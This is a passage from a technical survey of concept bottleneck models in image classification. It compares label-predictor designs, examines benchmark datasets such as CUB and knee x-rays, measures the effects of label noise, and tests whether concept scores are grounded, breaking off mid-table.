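Another way to shorten explanations is to make the concept scores sparse, so that only a few concepts are active in each image. Suppose a model has 500 concepts, 50 of them active in a given image and 50 with nonzero weights for a given class. If the two sets are unrelated, about five concepts contribute to that class's score. Sparse weights limit each class to a fixed set of concepts, which a developer can audit before deployment. With sparse concept scores, the list of active concepts can change completely from image to image. It also omits any concept that g has missed, so a user who reads only that list wouldn't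 think to correct the error. Knab and colleagues found few systematic comparisons of the two approaches and consider their relative advantages unclear. For a model whose users will make corrections, sparse weights seem the safer default.

### When exactly one concept should count

Suppose a clinic flags a knee for possible partial replacement when the joint space is narrow on exactly one side. Let c₁ be 1 if the inner side is narrow and c₂ be 1 if the outer side is. A linear f flags the knee when w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b is above 0. To follow the clinic's rule, it would need

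- b ≤ 0 when neither side is narrow,
- w₁ + b > 0 when only the inner side is,
- w₂ + b > 0 when only the outer side is,
- w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 when both are.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding the first and last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. No weights satisfy both, so a linear f gets at most three of the four cases right. Ordinary logistic regression does worse. If the four cases are equally common, its loss is lowest when every weight is zero, so it gives each knee a probability of 50%.

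A decision tree with two levels handles the rule easily. It splits on the inner side first, then on the outer side in both branches:

- inner side not narrow: flag the knee if the outer side is narrow;
- inner side narrow: flag the knee if the outer side is not narrow.

With a tree, correcting the inner-side concept flips the label to whichever value is right given the outer side. The standard fitting algorithm can still fail to find this tree, because it picks the split that helps most on its own, and here neither concept alone predicts the label.

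A developer can also keep the weighted sum and add products of concepts. The expression c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂ equals 1 when exactly one concept is present and 0 otherwise. But 112 concepts have 6,216 pairs, so the weights need a sparsity penalty.

### Why corrections helped a linear predictor less

When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer f in their knee x-ray models with a single linear layer, the models were about as accurate as before, but correcting concepts helped less. They wrote that they did not know why. Corrections helped less even in independently trained models, so a mismatch between predicted and true concepts can't be the whole explanation.

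One plausible explanation is that errors in g hide the weakness of a linear f until someone corrects them. In the clinic example, suppose g gets each concept right 70% of the time, with independent errors. The tree is right when both predictions are right or both are wrong:

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

The best linear f might flag every knee with at least one narrow side. It agrees with the tree on three of the four combinations, so its accuracy is 0.75 × 0.58 + 0.25 × 0.42 = 0.54, close to the tree's 0.58. After a radiologist corrects both concepts, the tree is always right and the linear f is right 75% of the time.

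The real knee grade probably isn't an exact weighted sum of the ten readings either, since radiologists assign it in stages from combinations of spurs and narrowing. Fitting both kinds of f to the true readings and comparing their errors would test this explanation.

Leakage is another likely cause in jointly trained models. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) took three artificial tasks whose labels a linear f could compute perfectly from the true concepts, then added nonlinear terms to the rules. The linear f's accuracy on the true concepts fell from 100% to 69%, 81% and 86%. They also trained full models jointly on both versions of each task, with weak, medium and strong concept losses. Leakage was higher in seven of the nine comparisons when the linear f could not represent the rule, and a stronger concept loss generally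 did not offset the increase.

In the clinic example, joint training could push g to raise the "inner side" score only when exactly one side is narrow. The linear f would then predict well, but a correction would erase the information f relied on. Parisini and colleagues also found that their leakage scores strongly predict how well a model responds to corrections. Leakage can't explain the gap in the independent models, though, because their f never trains on g's scores.

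One recommended approach is to fit several label predictors to the true concepts before training anything else, starting with a linear one. If the linear predictor does much worse than a flexible network, the developer has to either accept a less readable predictor or expect more leakage.

The effect of corrections depends on more than the form of f. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) found that on SkinCon, a set of skin-disease photographs, making corrections in any of the tested orders increased the average task error of sequential and joint models.

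### Trees for choosing corrections and finding leaks

Trees can also help decide which concept a person should check. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) copies the label predictor's behaviour into a sum of small decision trees, which can pick up concepts that matter only in combination. On TravelingBirds, a version of the bird dataset with changed backgrounds, seven corrections chosen with the trees gave the same accuracy as 30 chosen with a linear model. In one comparison, the linear model's suggestions were worse than a random order.

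*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* locates leakage by fitting one decision tree to hard concepts and another to soft ones, then comparing their decision paths. Suppose the hard tree puts two species in the same leaf because both have red wings and short bills. If the soft tree then separates them by whether the "red wing" score exceeds 0.93, the extra split depends on something other than whether the wing is red. The developer can see which birds the leakage affects and allow the extra splits for some groups but not others. *Concept Flow Models* points out that the method needs true concept labels.

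Trees become hard to read as the number of classes grows. A tree for 200 species needs at least 200 leaves. Some trees in this literature are also "soft", meaning that every leaf contributes a little to every prediction.

### Predictors that pick a rule

Logical rules are another readable alternative. The Deep Concept Reasoner (Barbiero et al., 2023) builds a new rule for each input. A neural network selects which concepts to include in the rule and which of those to negate, and the model then evaluates the rule on the concept scores. For one knee, the rule might be "inner side narrow and outer side not narrow". A user can read each rule but can't review all the rules in advance because there is no fixed list.

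Debot and colleagues (2024) fixed this by having the model learn a limited memory of rules. A network called the selector looks at the input and picks a rule, which the model applies to the concepts. The exactly-one case needs just two rules, one for each side. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, extended the idea from logical rules to any kind of formula:

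p(y | x) = Σₘ p(m | x) p(y | ĉ, tₘ)

Here tₘ is the m-th formula and p(m | x) is the probability the selector assigns to it. In one version, every formula is a weighted sum. In the other, the user lists the operations they understand, such as addition and multiplication, and a search program looks for formulas that use only those. The search runs after the main training, so another user can ask for different operations without retraining the concept predictor or the selector. On tasks with many concepts, these formulas outperformed logical rules by up to 65%.

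De Santis and colleagues also prove that enough linear formulas can approximate any continuous function of the concepts. Their bound on the error shrinks as M^(−2/k) for M formulas and k concepts, so the number of formulas needed can be large. Halving the bound takes twice as many formulas with two concepts and 32 times as many with ten.

The main problem with all of these designs is that the selector takes the input directly, which makes it a side channel. With one formula per class, each formula could always return its own class, and the selector would then act as an ordinary classifier. Even a selector that doesn't do this can interfere with corrections. Suppose a model for the clinic's rule has two formulas, "same as the outer side" for knees whose inner side is fine and "opposite of the outer side" for the rest. If the model wrongly predicts that the inner side is fine, it uses the first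 formula. If a radiologist then corrects the inner side, the label doesn't change, because neither formula contains that concept and the selector doesn't use the correction. A selector that used only the concept scores would avoid this, but it would be less accurate when the concepts are incomplete.

A rule can also be correct and readable but sensitive to concept errors. One benchmark in *Measuring What Matters* involves checking whether a Sudoku board is valid. It has 27 concepts, one for the validity of each row, column and block, and the board is valid only if all 27 are. If g makes independent errors on 1% of concepts, the model rejects 1 − 0.99²⁷, or about 24%, of valid boards.

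### Spreading the decision over a hierarchy

*Concept Flow Models* uses several small linear layers arranged in a tree. To build the tree, it averages the CLIP vectors of each class's images and repeatedly merges the closest groups, which might put cats with dogs and keep animals separate from vehicles. At each branching point, a sparse linear model selects that point's concepts from a language model's suggestions, and a linear layer on those concepts gives the probability of each branch. The probability of a class is the product of the branch probabilities along its path, adjusted by a learned factor for each class. For example, if an image has probabilities of 0.95 for "animal", 0.9 for "domesticated" and 0.8 for "cat", the product is 0.68 before the adjustment.

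The table compares this design with LaBo's single linear layer, with the same total number of concepts for both. The numbers in brackets are the effective number of concepts per class.

| Dataset | LaBo | Concept Flow Models | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% (58) | 91.6% (7) | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.0% (184) | 72.3% (55) | 77.5% |
| UCF-101 (actions) | 84.6% (191) | 84.6% (46) | 95.0% |
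| CUB | 65.1% (358) | 65.7% (109) | 71.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 69.9% (369) | 70.8% (92) | 75.3% |

The hierarchy matches the flat model with far fewer concepts per class, but 109 concepts per bird species is still too many to read. None of the models in this comparison were trained with a sparsity penalty, and an elastic net would have shortened the flat models' lists of concepts too.

The hierarchy keeps unrelated concepts out of an explanation. For a picture of a cat, the flat model used "vehicle body paint" and "side doors", which the hierarchy assigns to the vehicle branch. The concept scores can still be wrong, however. The hierarchical model's explanation for a belted kingfisher included orange streaks that the bird did not have. Deeper trees were also less accurate for a fixed number of concepts, because each branching point gets fewer concepts and errors add up along the path.

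### Modelling how concepts interact

CLIP's scores for related concepts tend to rise together, so a picture of a cat's face may get a high score for "tail". Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026), in *CHOQOLATE*, group such concepts with a Choquet integral, a formula from decision theory that generalises the weighted average:

C(u) = Σⱼ aⱼuⱼ + Σ_{j<l} [ bⱼₗ min(uⱼ, uₗ) + cⱼₗ max(uⱼ, uₗ) ]

The u's are concept scores between 0 and 1, and the weights a, b and c are nonnegative and sum to 1. The minimum is high only when both concepts are present, so it behaves like "and", while the maximum behaves like "or". Suppose "ear" scores 0.9 and "muzzle" 0.2, and the weights are 0.2 on "ear" alone, 0.5 on the minimum and 0.3 on the maximum. The result is 0.18 + 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.55.

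Each concept's share of the result is its own weight plus half the weight of each pair it belongs to. This share is its Shapley value, a standard way to divide credit among interacting inputs. Here "ear" gets 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 and "muzzle" gets 0.4.

The model uses one layer of these formulas to combine the concepts into eight nodes and another to turn the nodes into class scores. Training tended to give each node a few related concepts, although this was not required. When every method used eight nodes, CHOQOLATE had the best accuracy on two of four datasets and the second best on the other two. On the dataset with 200 bird species, for which eight nodes are very few, it reached only 34.2%, compared with 35.8% for the best competitor.

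A user can delete a misleading concept after training by setting all its weights to zero, but has to know which concepts are misleading. Kazmierczak and colleagues tried this on Waterbirds, where backgrounds are misleading clues to the type of bird. Removing the background concepts raised accuracy on the hardest group of images from 46.5% to 68.3%, though the result varied by about ten points between runs.

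Because the weights are nonnegative, no formula can count a concept as evidence against a class, and explanations never include the absence of a concept. The exactly-one rule still almost fits. The model could use the maximum of the two concepts as the score for "flag" and the minimum as the score for "don't flag", and the maximum minus the minimum is 1 when exactly one concept is present. But the two scores tie when neither side or both sides are narrow, and no other weights on these two concepts break the tie, because the weights always sum to 1. The number of weights also grows with the square of the number of concepts, so with 226 concepts each node has 51,076 weights.

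### Comparing an image with an ideal example

Zhang and colleagues replace the weights with prototypes. Each class has a prototype, a list of zeros and ones marking which concepts a typical example has. The model adds up the absolute differences between the concept scores and each prototype, then picks the class with the smallest total. In one example, the prototype is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0) and the scores are (0.7, 0.9, 0.1, 1, 0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2), so the distance is 1.4. The seventh concept, which the class should lack, contributes the most, 0.5, so a user would check it first.

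The distance also gives a measure of uncertainty. On held-out examples, the developer records the distance from each image to the prototype of its true class and chooses a threshold q that covers, for example, 90% of these distances. For a new image, the model returns every class whose prototype is within q of the image. This method, called conformal prediction, guarantees that the set contains the true class at least about 90% of the time on average, as long as the new images resemble the held-out ones. The model may return three species for an ambiguous bird. It may return none for a very strange picture, which is a sign that the model is unreliable on that picture.

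Like logistic regression, the predictor from Zhang and colleagues can't capture complex interactions between concepts, although they motivate the design partly by that limitation of logistic regression. For a score ĉ between 0 and 1, the difference from a prototype value of 1 is 1 − ĉ and the difference from 0 is ĉ, so the total distance is a linear function of the scores with every weight equal to 1 or −1. With one prototype per class, the predictor can't represent the exactly-one rule either. Its advantages are that the rules are short and that the model can decline to answer.

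### Language models as label predictors

A language model can also act as f by predicting the label from a text list of the predicted concepts. Two of the three such works in Knab and colleagues' table need no training, because a vision-language model supplies the concepts and the language model has already learned something about the task. A user can correct a concept by editing the list. A list that contains only words such as "present" and "absent" also can't carry the tiny score differences that leak information in soft models.

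The drawback of using a language model to compute the label is that nobody can interpret its weights, and the reasons it gives may not match how it reached the answer. A developer can still test it by changing one concept at a time and checking that the label shifts in the right direction.

The opposite arrangement is easier to audit. In the typed decision models that *Measuring What Matters* describes, a language model answers a fixed set of questions about the input, and an explicit rule turns the answers into a decision. The language model is the concept predictor, and the rule is f, which stays readable.

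### Have people tested these designs?

There is little evidence that people understand the richer designs better than a short list of weights. Kazmierczak and colleagues measure readability with two computed scores, which capture how few concepts dominate each node and how strongly those concepts correlate. As evidence of readability, *Concept Flow Models* relies on the number of concepts per class and on example decision paths. Zhang and colleagues cite a psychological theory of categorisation to argue that people recognise categories by the presence or absence of salient features.

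Bogani and colleagues tested people with different kinds of support, but they didn't vary how the model computed the label. A study of label predictors could give each group of participants a different label predictor f, with the same concept scores and similar accuracy, then ask them to predict how the label will change when they correct a concept.

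## What do the benchmark datasets measure?

Most published results on concept bottleneck models come from a few datasets, especially the CUB bird photographs. According to *Measuring What Matters*, very few real datasets have concept labels. The table lists the most widely used ones, plus two synthetic sets. Shapes3d consists of computer-drawn scenes. The other, from *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025), consists of realistic generated pictures of birds, each with one altered feature.

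| Dataset | Size | Concepts | Who labelled them | Level of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 11,788 photographs, 200 bird species | 312, with 112 in common use | One crowdworker per photograph | Instance-level at first, class-level in common use |
| Osteoarthritis Initiative | 36,369 observations of knees, 4 grades | 18, with 10 in common use | Radiologists | Instance-level |
| Animals with Attributes 2 | 37,322 images, 50 kinds of animal | 85 | People who judged each kind of animal | Class-level |
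| CelebA | Over 200,000 photographs of faces | 40, often only 6 in use | A labelling company | Instance-level |
| Shapes3d | 480,000 drawn scenes | 42 | The program that drew them | Instance-level |
| SUB | 38,400 generated birds, 33 species | 32 | The generating prompt, with checks by a model and by people | Instance-level |

For the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues dropped eight of the 18 concepts because each was absent from at least 95% of the training images. Two radiologists assessed the grade and the joint space narrowing, with a procedure for settling some disagreements, but only one assessed each of the other concepts. Most of the "true" values used in the correction experiments are therefore a single radiologist's judgment.

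In Animals with Attributes 2, all photographs of zebras have the same attribute labels. The 85 attributes include "stripes", which a photograph can show, but also "domestic", which a model can only infer from the kind of animal.

CelebA has no standard classification task, so researchers build one. They usually take the eight most balanced attributes and make both the concepts and the label from them, as in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). In the common version, the 256 classes are the 2⁸ combinations of the eight attributes, and the model gets only six of the attributes as concepts. Knowing those six still leaves four possible classes. If the other two attributes were evenly split and unrelated to the six, the best possible accuracy would be 25%. This helps explain why Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept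 Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, got only 28.3% with an ordinary joint model.

Researchers make an incomplete version of the bird task by deleting concepts. CUB's attributes fall into 28 groups, such as wing colour and bill shape. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a version with seven of the groups, which leaves 22 concepts for the same 200 species.

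### How 312 bird attributes became 112

Only one crowdworker labelled each photograph in CUB, marking the 312 attributes as present or absent and rating the certainty of each answer from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definitely). Most later work uses a version by Koh and colleagues, which takes the majority vote within each species and keeps the 112 attributes that at least ten species share.

The vote can erase real differences between birds. Suppose a species has 60 photographs, 35 of red males and 25 of brown females. The vote labels all 60 birds red and none of them brown, so both labels are wrong for every female.

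### Looking up the concepts

After the vote, each species has its own fixed row of 112 labels. A model that recognises the species can therefore output its row from memory and score 100% concept accuracy without examining the bird's wings or bill. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compares this to using the predicted species as the key to a look-up table.

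The usual accuracy figures can't rule this out. Koh and colleagues' joint model got the species wrong for 19.9% of images and got 3.1% of concepts wrong. A model that only predicted the species and looked up its row of concepts would have the same error rates if its wrong guesses differed from the correct species on about 16% of concepts (0.031 / 0.199), or 17 of the 112. That is plausible for birds similar enough to confuse.

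Being able to look up a species from its concepts also affects what corrections measure. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that correcting every concept raised species accuracy to 99.8%. But a user who corrects every concept has in effect entered the species. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that their correction results on CUB are optimistic, because they assume that experts make no mistakes and that birds of a species always share the same concepts.

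Bader and colleagues built SUB to test whether a model predicts a bird's features from the picture or from its species. Each picture shows a known species with one feature changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. A model that uses the crown's appearance should predict yellow, while one that relies on the features listed for blue jays will predict blue.

Such pictures are hard to make, because an image generator prompted for a blue jay with a yellow crown tends to draw an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generate two pictures in parallel from the same random noise, one of the altered jay and one of a bird with a yellow crown. At each step, the method averages the generator's predictions for the two pictures wherever they are similar. It gradually loosens this link so that the pictures end up different, then discards the second one. For each pairing of species and feature,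 the researchers made 500 pictures, used a vision-language model to check for the new feature, and kept the 50 clearest. After people had checked a sample, 768 pairings remained.

Bader and colleagues found that bottleneck models could not reliably detect the changed features, whether trained on class-level or per-image labels. Vision-language models also failed. Wrongly drawn features are unlikely to be the main cause, because the researchers discarded any feature that annotators confirmed less than 90% of the time. Generated pictures could cause errors in a model trained on photographs in other ways. But in the researchers' example, the model gave the altered blue jay exactly the same row of concepts as an ordinary blue jay, which looks much more like looking up the species' usual features than a general failure on generated pictures.

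*Measuring What Matters* uses synthetic datasets in which researchers can set the concepts, the type of data and the quality of the annotations. They can therefore tell whether a failure comes from the model or from the labels.

### Do the class-level labels match the photographs?

Saralajew and colleagues compared the class-level labels with the crowdworkers' original labels for the same 112 concepts. The two sets matched for about 82% of image–concept pairs, so an average photograph has about 20 conflicting labels. Most attributes are absent from most birds, so much of the agreement is probably on absent attributes that are easy to label.

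Workers' uncertainty explains little of the mismatch. When the researchers kept only the labels with the highest certainty rating, about 55% of them, agreement rose only to about 84%. In roughly 65% of the conflicts, the worker saw an attribute that the class-level label marks as absent, as with the brown females. In the rest, the worker did not see an attribute that the class-level label marks as present, often because the bird's pose or an object in front of it hid the attribute.

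Koh and colleagues' models match the class-level labels on about 97% of pairs. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model reporting what each photograph shows would match them on only about 82%, so a score far above that must come partly from recognising the species. The argument is mostly right, but 82% is too low a limit because the workers' labels also contain errors. Where a worker's label is wrong and the class-level label is right, a model that reports the photograph correctly will match the class-level label.

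Ordinary bottleneck models trained on class-level labels were about 81% accurate against the workers' per-image labels, almost exactly what copying each species' class-level labels would achieve. Models trained on the workers' labels were 80% accurate against those labels but 84% accurate against the class-level ones, which they had never seen, probably because training averaged out some of the workers' mistakes. Per-image labels are therefore more useful for training than their noise suggests. Saralajew and colleagues also give doubtful labels less weight, from 0.1 for the lowest certainty rating to 1 for the highest.

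### How well do true concepts predict the species?

Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers to name the species from the workers' 112 labels alone. They tried logistic regression, a small neural network and boosted decision trees. The neural network did best, with 37.5% accuracy. Random guessing would give 0.5%, while reported accuracies for bottleneck models are commonly 70% or more. The test would be uninformative with class-level labels, because each species has a unique set of them.

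A model that sees the photograph can legitimately do better than 37.5%, so that figure is a reference point and not a ceiling. One worker's errors mislead the classifier, while a model trained on thousands of photographs may learn to recognise a concept more reliably than a single worker did. Yes-or-no labels also discard detail. A photograph shows how long a bill is, but the label records only whether the worker called it long. Using only the most certain labels made the classifiers considerably worse, because it removed too much information.

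Comparing 37.5% with 70% is also somewhat unfair, because the models that reach 70% were trained on class-level labels. A joint bottleneck model trained on the workers' labels reached 58.2%, still far above the reference. Some of that difference may come from legitimate visual detail, but the researchers' further tests, which restrict the part of the image that each concept score can use, suggest that much of it does not.

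### What wrong labels do to a model

Park and colleagues measured the effect of labelling errors by flipping each concept label in the training data with a fixed probability, then training bottleneck models on the result. The table shows accuracy on the bird images. Independent and sequential training use the same concept predictor, so they have the same concept accuracy.

| Labels flipped | Concepts, independent and sequential | Species, independent | Species, sequential | Concepts, joint | Species, joint |
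|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 85.9% | 75.2% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 59.3% | 78.4% | 69.2% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 47.0% | 67.6% | 59.8% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 6.1% | 57.3% | 50.1% |

The independent model's species accuracy was 74.3% with clean labels. Flipping 10% of the concept labels lowered it by 16.6 points, and flipping 40% left the model almost useless. Flipping species labels did little harm by comparison. On Animals with Attributes 2, the independent model lost only 9.4 points with 30% of labels flipped, but its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 41.9% with 40% flipped.

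Flipping 10% of the labels does so much damage partly because most concepts are rare. A concept that only ten of the 200 species have would appear in about 240 of 4,796 training photographs. Flipping 10% of its labels leaves 216 correct "present" labels and adds about 456 false ones, so two thirds of the "present" labels are wrong. Flipping 40% leaves 144 correct ones and adds about 1,822 false ones, so 93% are wrong.

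Label noise harms some concepts much more than others. Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if its accuracy falls by more than the average, which was true of about 23% of concepts. When 40% of labels were flipped, accuracy was 39.6% on the susceptible concepts and 98.6% on the others. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights in the label predictor were all susceptible, so errors in these concepts could ruin the species prediction.

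Park and colleagues suggest that the susceptible concepts are semantically ambiguous. Rarity seems a better explanation, because the random flips affected clear and ambiguous concepts equally. An accuracy below 50% would also make sense if the model had learned to answer "absent" for attributes that the species does have.

Correcting the concepts after training can't fully fix an independent model, because its label predictor has also learned from wrong labels. When 40% of the training labels were flipped, the model reached only 53.1% even with every concept corrected.

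The joint model's species accuracy stayed much higher, at 50.1%, but its concept accuracy dropped to 57.3%, not far above random guessing. The label loss apparently caused the concept scores to encode information about the species. A developer who compared only species accuracy would choose the model with the least reliable concepts.

Real errors are less random than these, since an annotator is more likely to confuse red with rufous than with striped. Park and colleagues also flipped labels within groups of related concepts and found similar losses. But they added the errors after the majority vote, and a vote over dozens of photographs would have removed most independent mistakes at the 10% level. The results therefore apply most directly to tasks such as the knee x-rays, where developers can't pool labels across a class.

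Wrong labels do less harm when they are consistent. Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT which of CUB's concepts each species has. Its answers agreed with the human labels only 21.8% of the time, but a model trained on them reached 68.5% species accuracy, 5.8 points below the model trained on human labels. This is probably because every photograph of a species got the same labels, so the model could learn them as a code for the species even when they described the birds badly.

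### Training with imperfect labels

Park and colleagues' remedy during training is sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights w at which the loss L stays low even if the weights change slightly:

min over w of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε)

At each step, the method moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. Park and colleagues show that, for a simple two-layer model, this acts like a penalty on large activations and large final-layer weights, which makes it harder to fit individual wrong labels.

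The method produced modest gains. On the bird dataset, it raised the independent model's species accuracy from 50.3% to 54.2% with 20% of labels flipped, and from 4.0% to 5.0% with 40% flipped. It added 4.7 points with clean labels, so on this dataset it seems to improve training in general more than it offsets label noise. On the animal dataset, it helped more with noisy labels, adding 1.3 points with clean labels and 4.7 with 40% flipped.

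Correcting concepts at test time recovers more accuracy if the user starts with those the model is least certain about. With 20% of labels flipped, ten such corrections raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 82.0%, while ten random ones raised it to 62.1%. Combining the ten uncertainty-based corrections with sharpness-aware training gave 85.1%, but only 12.4% when 40% of labels were flipped. These gains are overstated for the birds, since each corrected class-level label is a clue to the species.

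Penaloza and colleagues change the loss instead. They point out that even accurate labels can become wrong during training, because developers usually crop images at random. A crop can remove a bird's tail while the image keeps its label for tail colour. Their method adapts direct preference optimisation, a way of training language models on pairs of better and worse answers. For each image, the model samples a set of concept values from its own predictions. The loss treats the dataset's labels as better than the sample, without assuming that the labels are correct. Where the sample and the label agree, nothing changes.

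If the model gives a concept's labelled value probability p, the usual loss pushes the concept's logit with strength 1 − p, and the new loss pushes it with an average strength of (1 − p)². At p = 0.5, this halves the push from 0.5 to 0.25. Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels therefore distort the gradient less. But the new loss also weakens the push from correct labels, and it weakens the push by the smallest proportion when the model is confident that the label is wrong. At p = 0.1, the strength falls only from 0.9 to 0.81. The proof alone is therefore weak evidence that the method favours correct labels over wrong ones.

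The experiments are more convincing. On the birds with no added errors, the new loss raised a joint model's species accuracy from 75.3% to 80.0%. In another test, Penaloza and colleagues used the crowdworkers' certainty ratings to make the errors more realistic, flipping 10% of the labels with the highest rating and up to 40% of those with the lowest. Species accuracy was 73.3% with the usual loss and 79.3% with the new one, and concept AUC, the chance that an image with a concept scores higher than one without it, rose from 0.876 to 0.913. On CelebA with no added errors, however, concept AUC fell from 0.873 to 0.857, while task accuracy rose from 28.3% to 31.0%.

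## Do concept predictors look at the right evidence?

A concept predictor can correctly identify a bird's tail color without using the tail. If black tails usually occur with black wings and a certain beak, the predictor can infer the tail color from those features, and its answer still counts as correct. Concept accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the score is grounded, meaning that it responds to the part of the image a person would inspect, or whether the label depends on the score alone.

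Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, worked out how accurate such indirect answers can be. Suppose a model already knows some concepts, and s of them are clues to another one. Each clue is present in at least a share β of images, and when present it gives the right answer with a probability of at least 1 − α. A predictor that uses only the clues can then have an error of at most

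α + (1 − β)^s

The second term is the chance that no clue is present, assuming the clues are independent. With ten clues, each present in 30% of images and right 98% of the time, the error is at most 0.02 + 0.028, or about 5%. So a model could predict tail colour with about 95% accuracy without using the tail.

The label may depend on more than the concept scores, even when those scores are accurate and grounded. In a concept embedding model, for example, the vectors that f receives can contain information that the scores lack.

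Poor grounding could also spoil corrections, as it did for the model whose "red wing" score indicated reeds. If a user inspects the tail and changes the score, the new value may mean something different from what f learned.

### Saliency maps and their limits

The easiest check is a saliency map, which colours each pixel by how much it contributed to an output. One common method, Integrated Gradients, gradually turns a baseline image into the real one and adds up each pixel's effect. Margeloiu and colleagues applied it to joint and independent bird models. For "wing pattern", both models' maps covered the whole bird. For "leg colour", three saliency methods all failed to highlight the leg. The researchers suspected, though, that existing saliency methods may not suit these models.

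*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2023) measures the distance between the strongest point of each saliency map and the annotated position of the body part. With layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output's value backwards through the network, the average distance was about 100 pixels in images 299 pixels wide. Two random points in such an image are about 156 pixels apart on average. With Integrated Gradients on the same model, the distance was about a third larger for most body parts. A bad map can therefore come from the saliency method as well as from the concept predictor.

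### Playing cards and chest x-rays

Furby and colleagues suspected that class-level labels partly caused the problem, since training on them doesn't require a model to separate one concept of a species from another. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, using generated images of three playing cards, with the individual cards as concepts and the poker hand as the label.

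In two versions of the dataset, the cards varied from image to image within each type of hand. For most concepts, 70% to 80% of the positive relevance fell on the concept's own card. For a network trained without concept labels, the share was 30% to 40%, about what an even spread over the three cards would give. In the third version, each type of hand always had the same three cards, and for most concepts little relevance fell on the concept's own card. For example, the two, three and four of hearts always appeared together, so the network could predict all three from any one of them. Concept accuracy was above 99.9% in all three versions, so it did not reveal this difference.

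Results were less clear on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest x-rays. Furby and colleagues used 13 findings as concepts, such as "fracture" and "lung opacity", and compared the maps with outlines drawn by radiologists. The average share of relevance inside the outlines peaked at just under 40%. Models trained on instance-level labels did better than those trained on class-level labels on some findings and worse on others, including lung opacity. The instance-level models' maps differed between findings, whereas the class-level models' maps highlighted similar regions for every finding. The labels were poor, because software had extracted them from written reports and the researchers counted uncertain findings as present.

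The card experiment therefore shows that an ordinary concept bottleneck model can learn grounded concepts when the labels are accurate and the concepts vary separately. The x-ray experiment only partly supports this for real images, and both experiments depend on saliency maps.

### Checking maps against body parts

CUB marks the positions of 15 body parts in each photograph, which allows a test on real images. In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) cropped each photograph to the bird and computed a map for each concept. They then drew a box 90 pixels wide around the map's strongest point and checked whether it contained the relevant body part.

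With eight different backbones, ordinary concept bottleneck models passed between 11.7% and 26.2% of the time. If the images were 224 pixels wide, the usual size for these networks, the box would cover 16% of the image, so the lowest scores would be about what a randomly placed box would get. Post-hoc models ranged from 10.7% to 46.4%. The researchers used the saliency method that gave these older models their best scores, but a low score could still come from a bad saliency map rather than a bad concept predictor.

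### Hiding the evidence

Hiding part of the image is a way to test what a concept predictor relies on without using saliency maps. If the tail-colour score depends on the tail, it should change when a black patch covers the tail and stay the same when the patch covers the head. Raman and colleagues measured the average change in the predicted concept value in both cases, on the birds and on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes whose concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons. ProbCBM is a variant that represents each concept by a probability distribution over vectors.

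| Dataset | Model | Concept's own region hidden | Another concept's region hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Plain bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Label-free | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Birds | Concept embedding | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Birds | ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | Plain bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | Concept embedding | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On the birds, the embedding and probabilistic models changed by at most 3.5 points whichever region the patch covered, and the plain model changed by about 11 points in both cases. Small changes are partly expected, because most attributes are absent from most birds and covering a tail shouldn't turn "absent" into "present". The difference between the two columns is more informative than the size of the changes, and on the birds there is almost none.

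The test can detect grounding when it exists. On simple drawings of triangles and squares, where the shape in one place doesn't help predict the shape in another, covering a shape changed the plain model's score for that shape by 0.5, while covering a different shape changed it by only 0.05. Raman and colleagues also searched for pixel changes outside the relevant shape that would alter the prediction as much as possible. These changes moved the score by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in seven-layer networks. Because the changes are highly artificial, they show that the predictor can be fooled from outside the relevant shape, but not that it normally uses information from there.

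Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, ran a similar test using only concepts that were present. After they blacked out the relevant body part, the label-free model's concept scores on the birds kept 87% of their value on average, and VLG-CBM's kept 90%. These figures make the models look slightly worse than they are, because the scores were probabilities and a model with no evidence left might still give 0.5, more than half of the original value.

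### Where the species information enters

Saralajew and colleagues combined several tests to find out how bird models become more accurate than their concepts seem to allow. They first checked whether the predicted species depends only on the concept scores. For each trained model, they froze the scores and fitted a linear probe to predict the species from them. If the model is much more accurate than the probe, it is probably using information other than the scores.

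| Model | Concept labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on concept scores | Gap in points |
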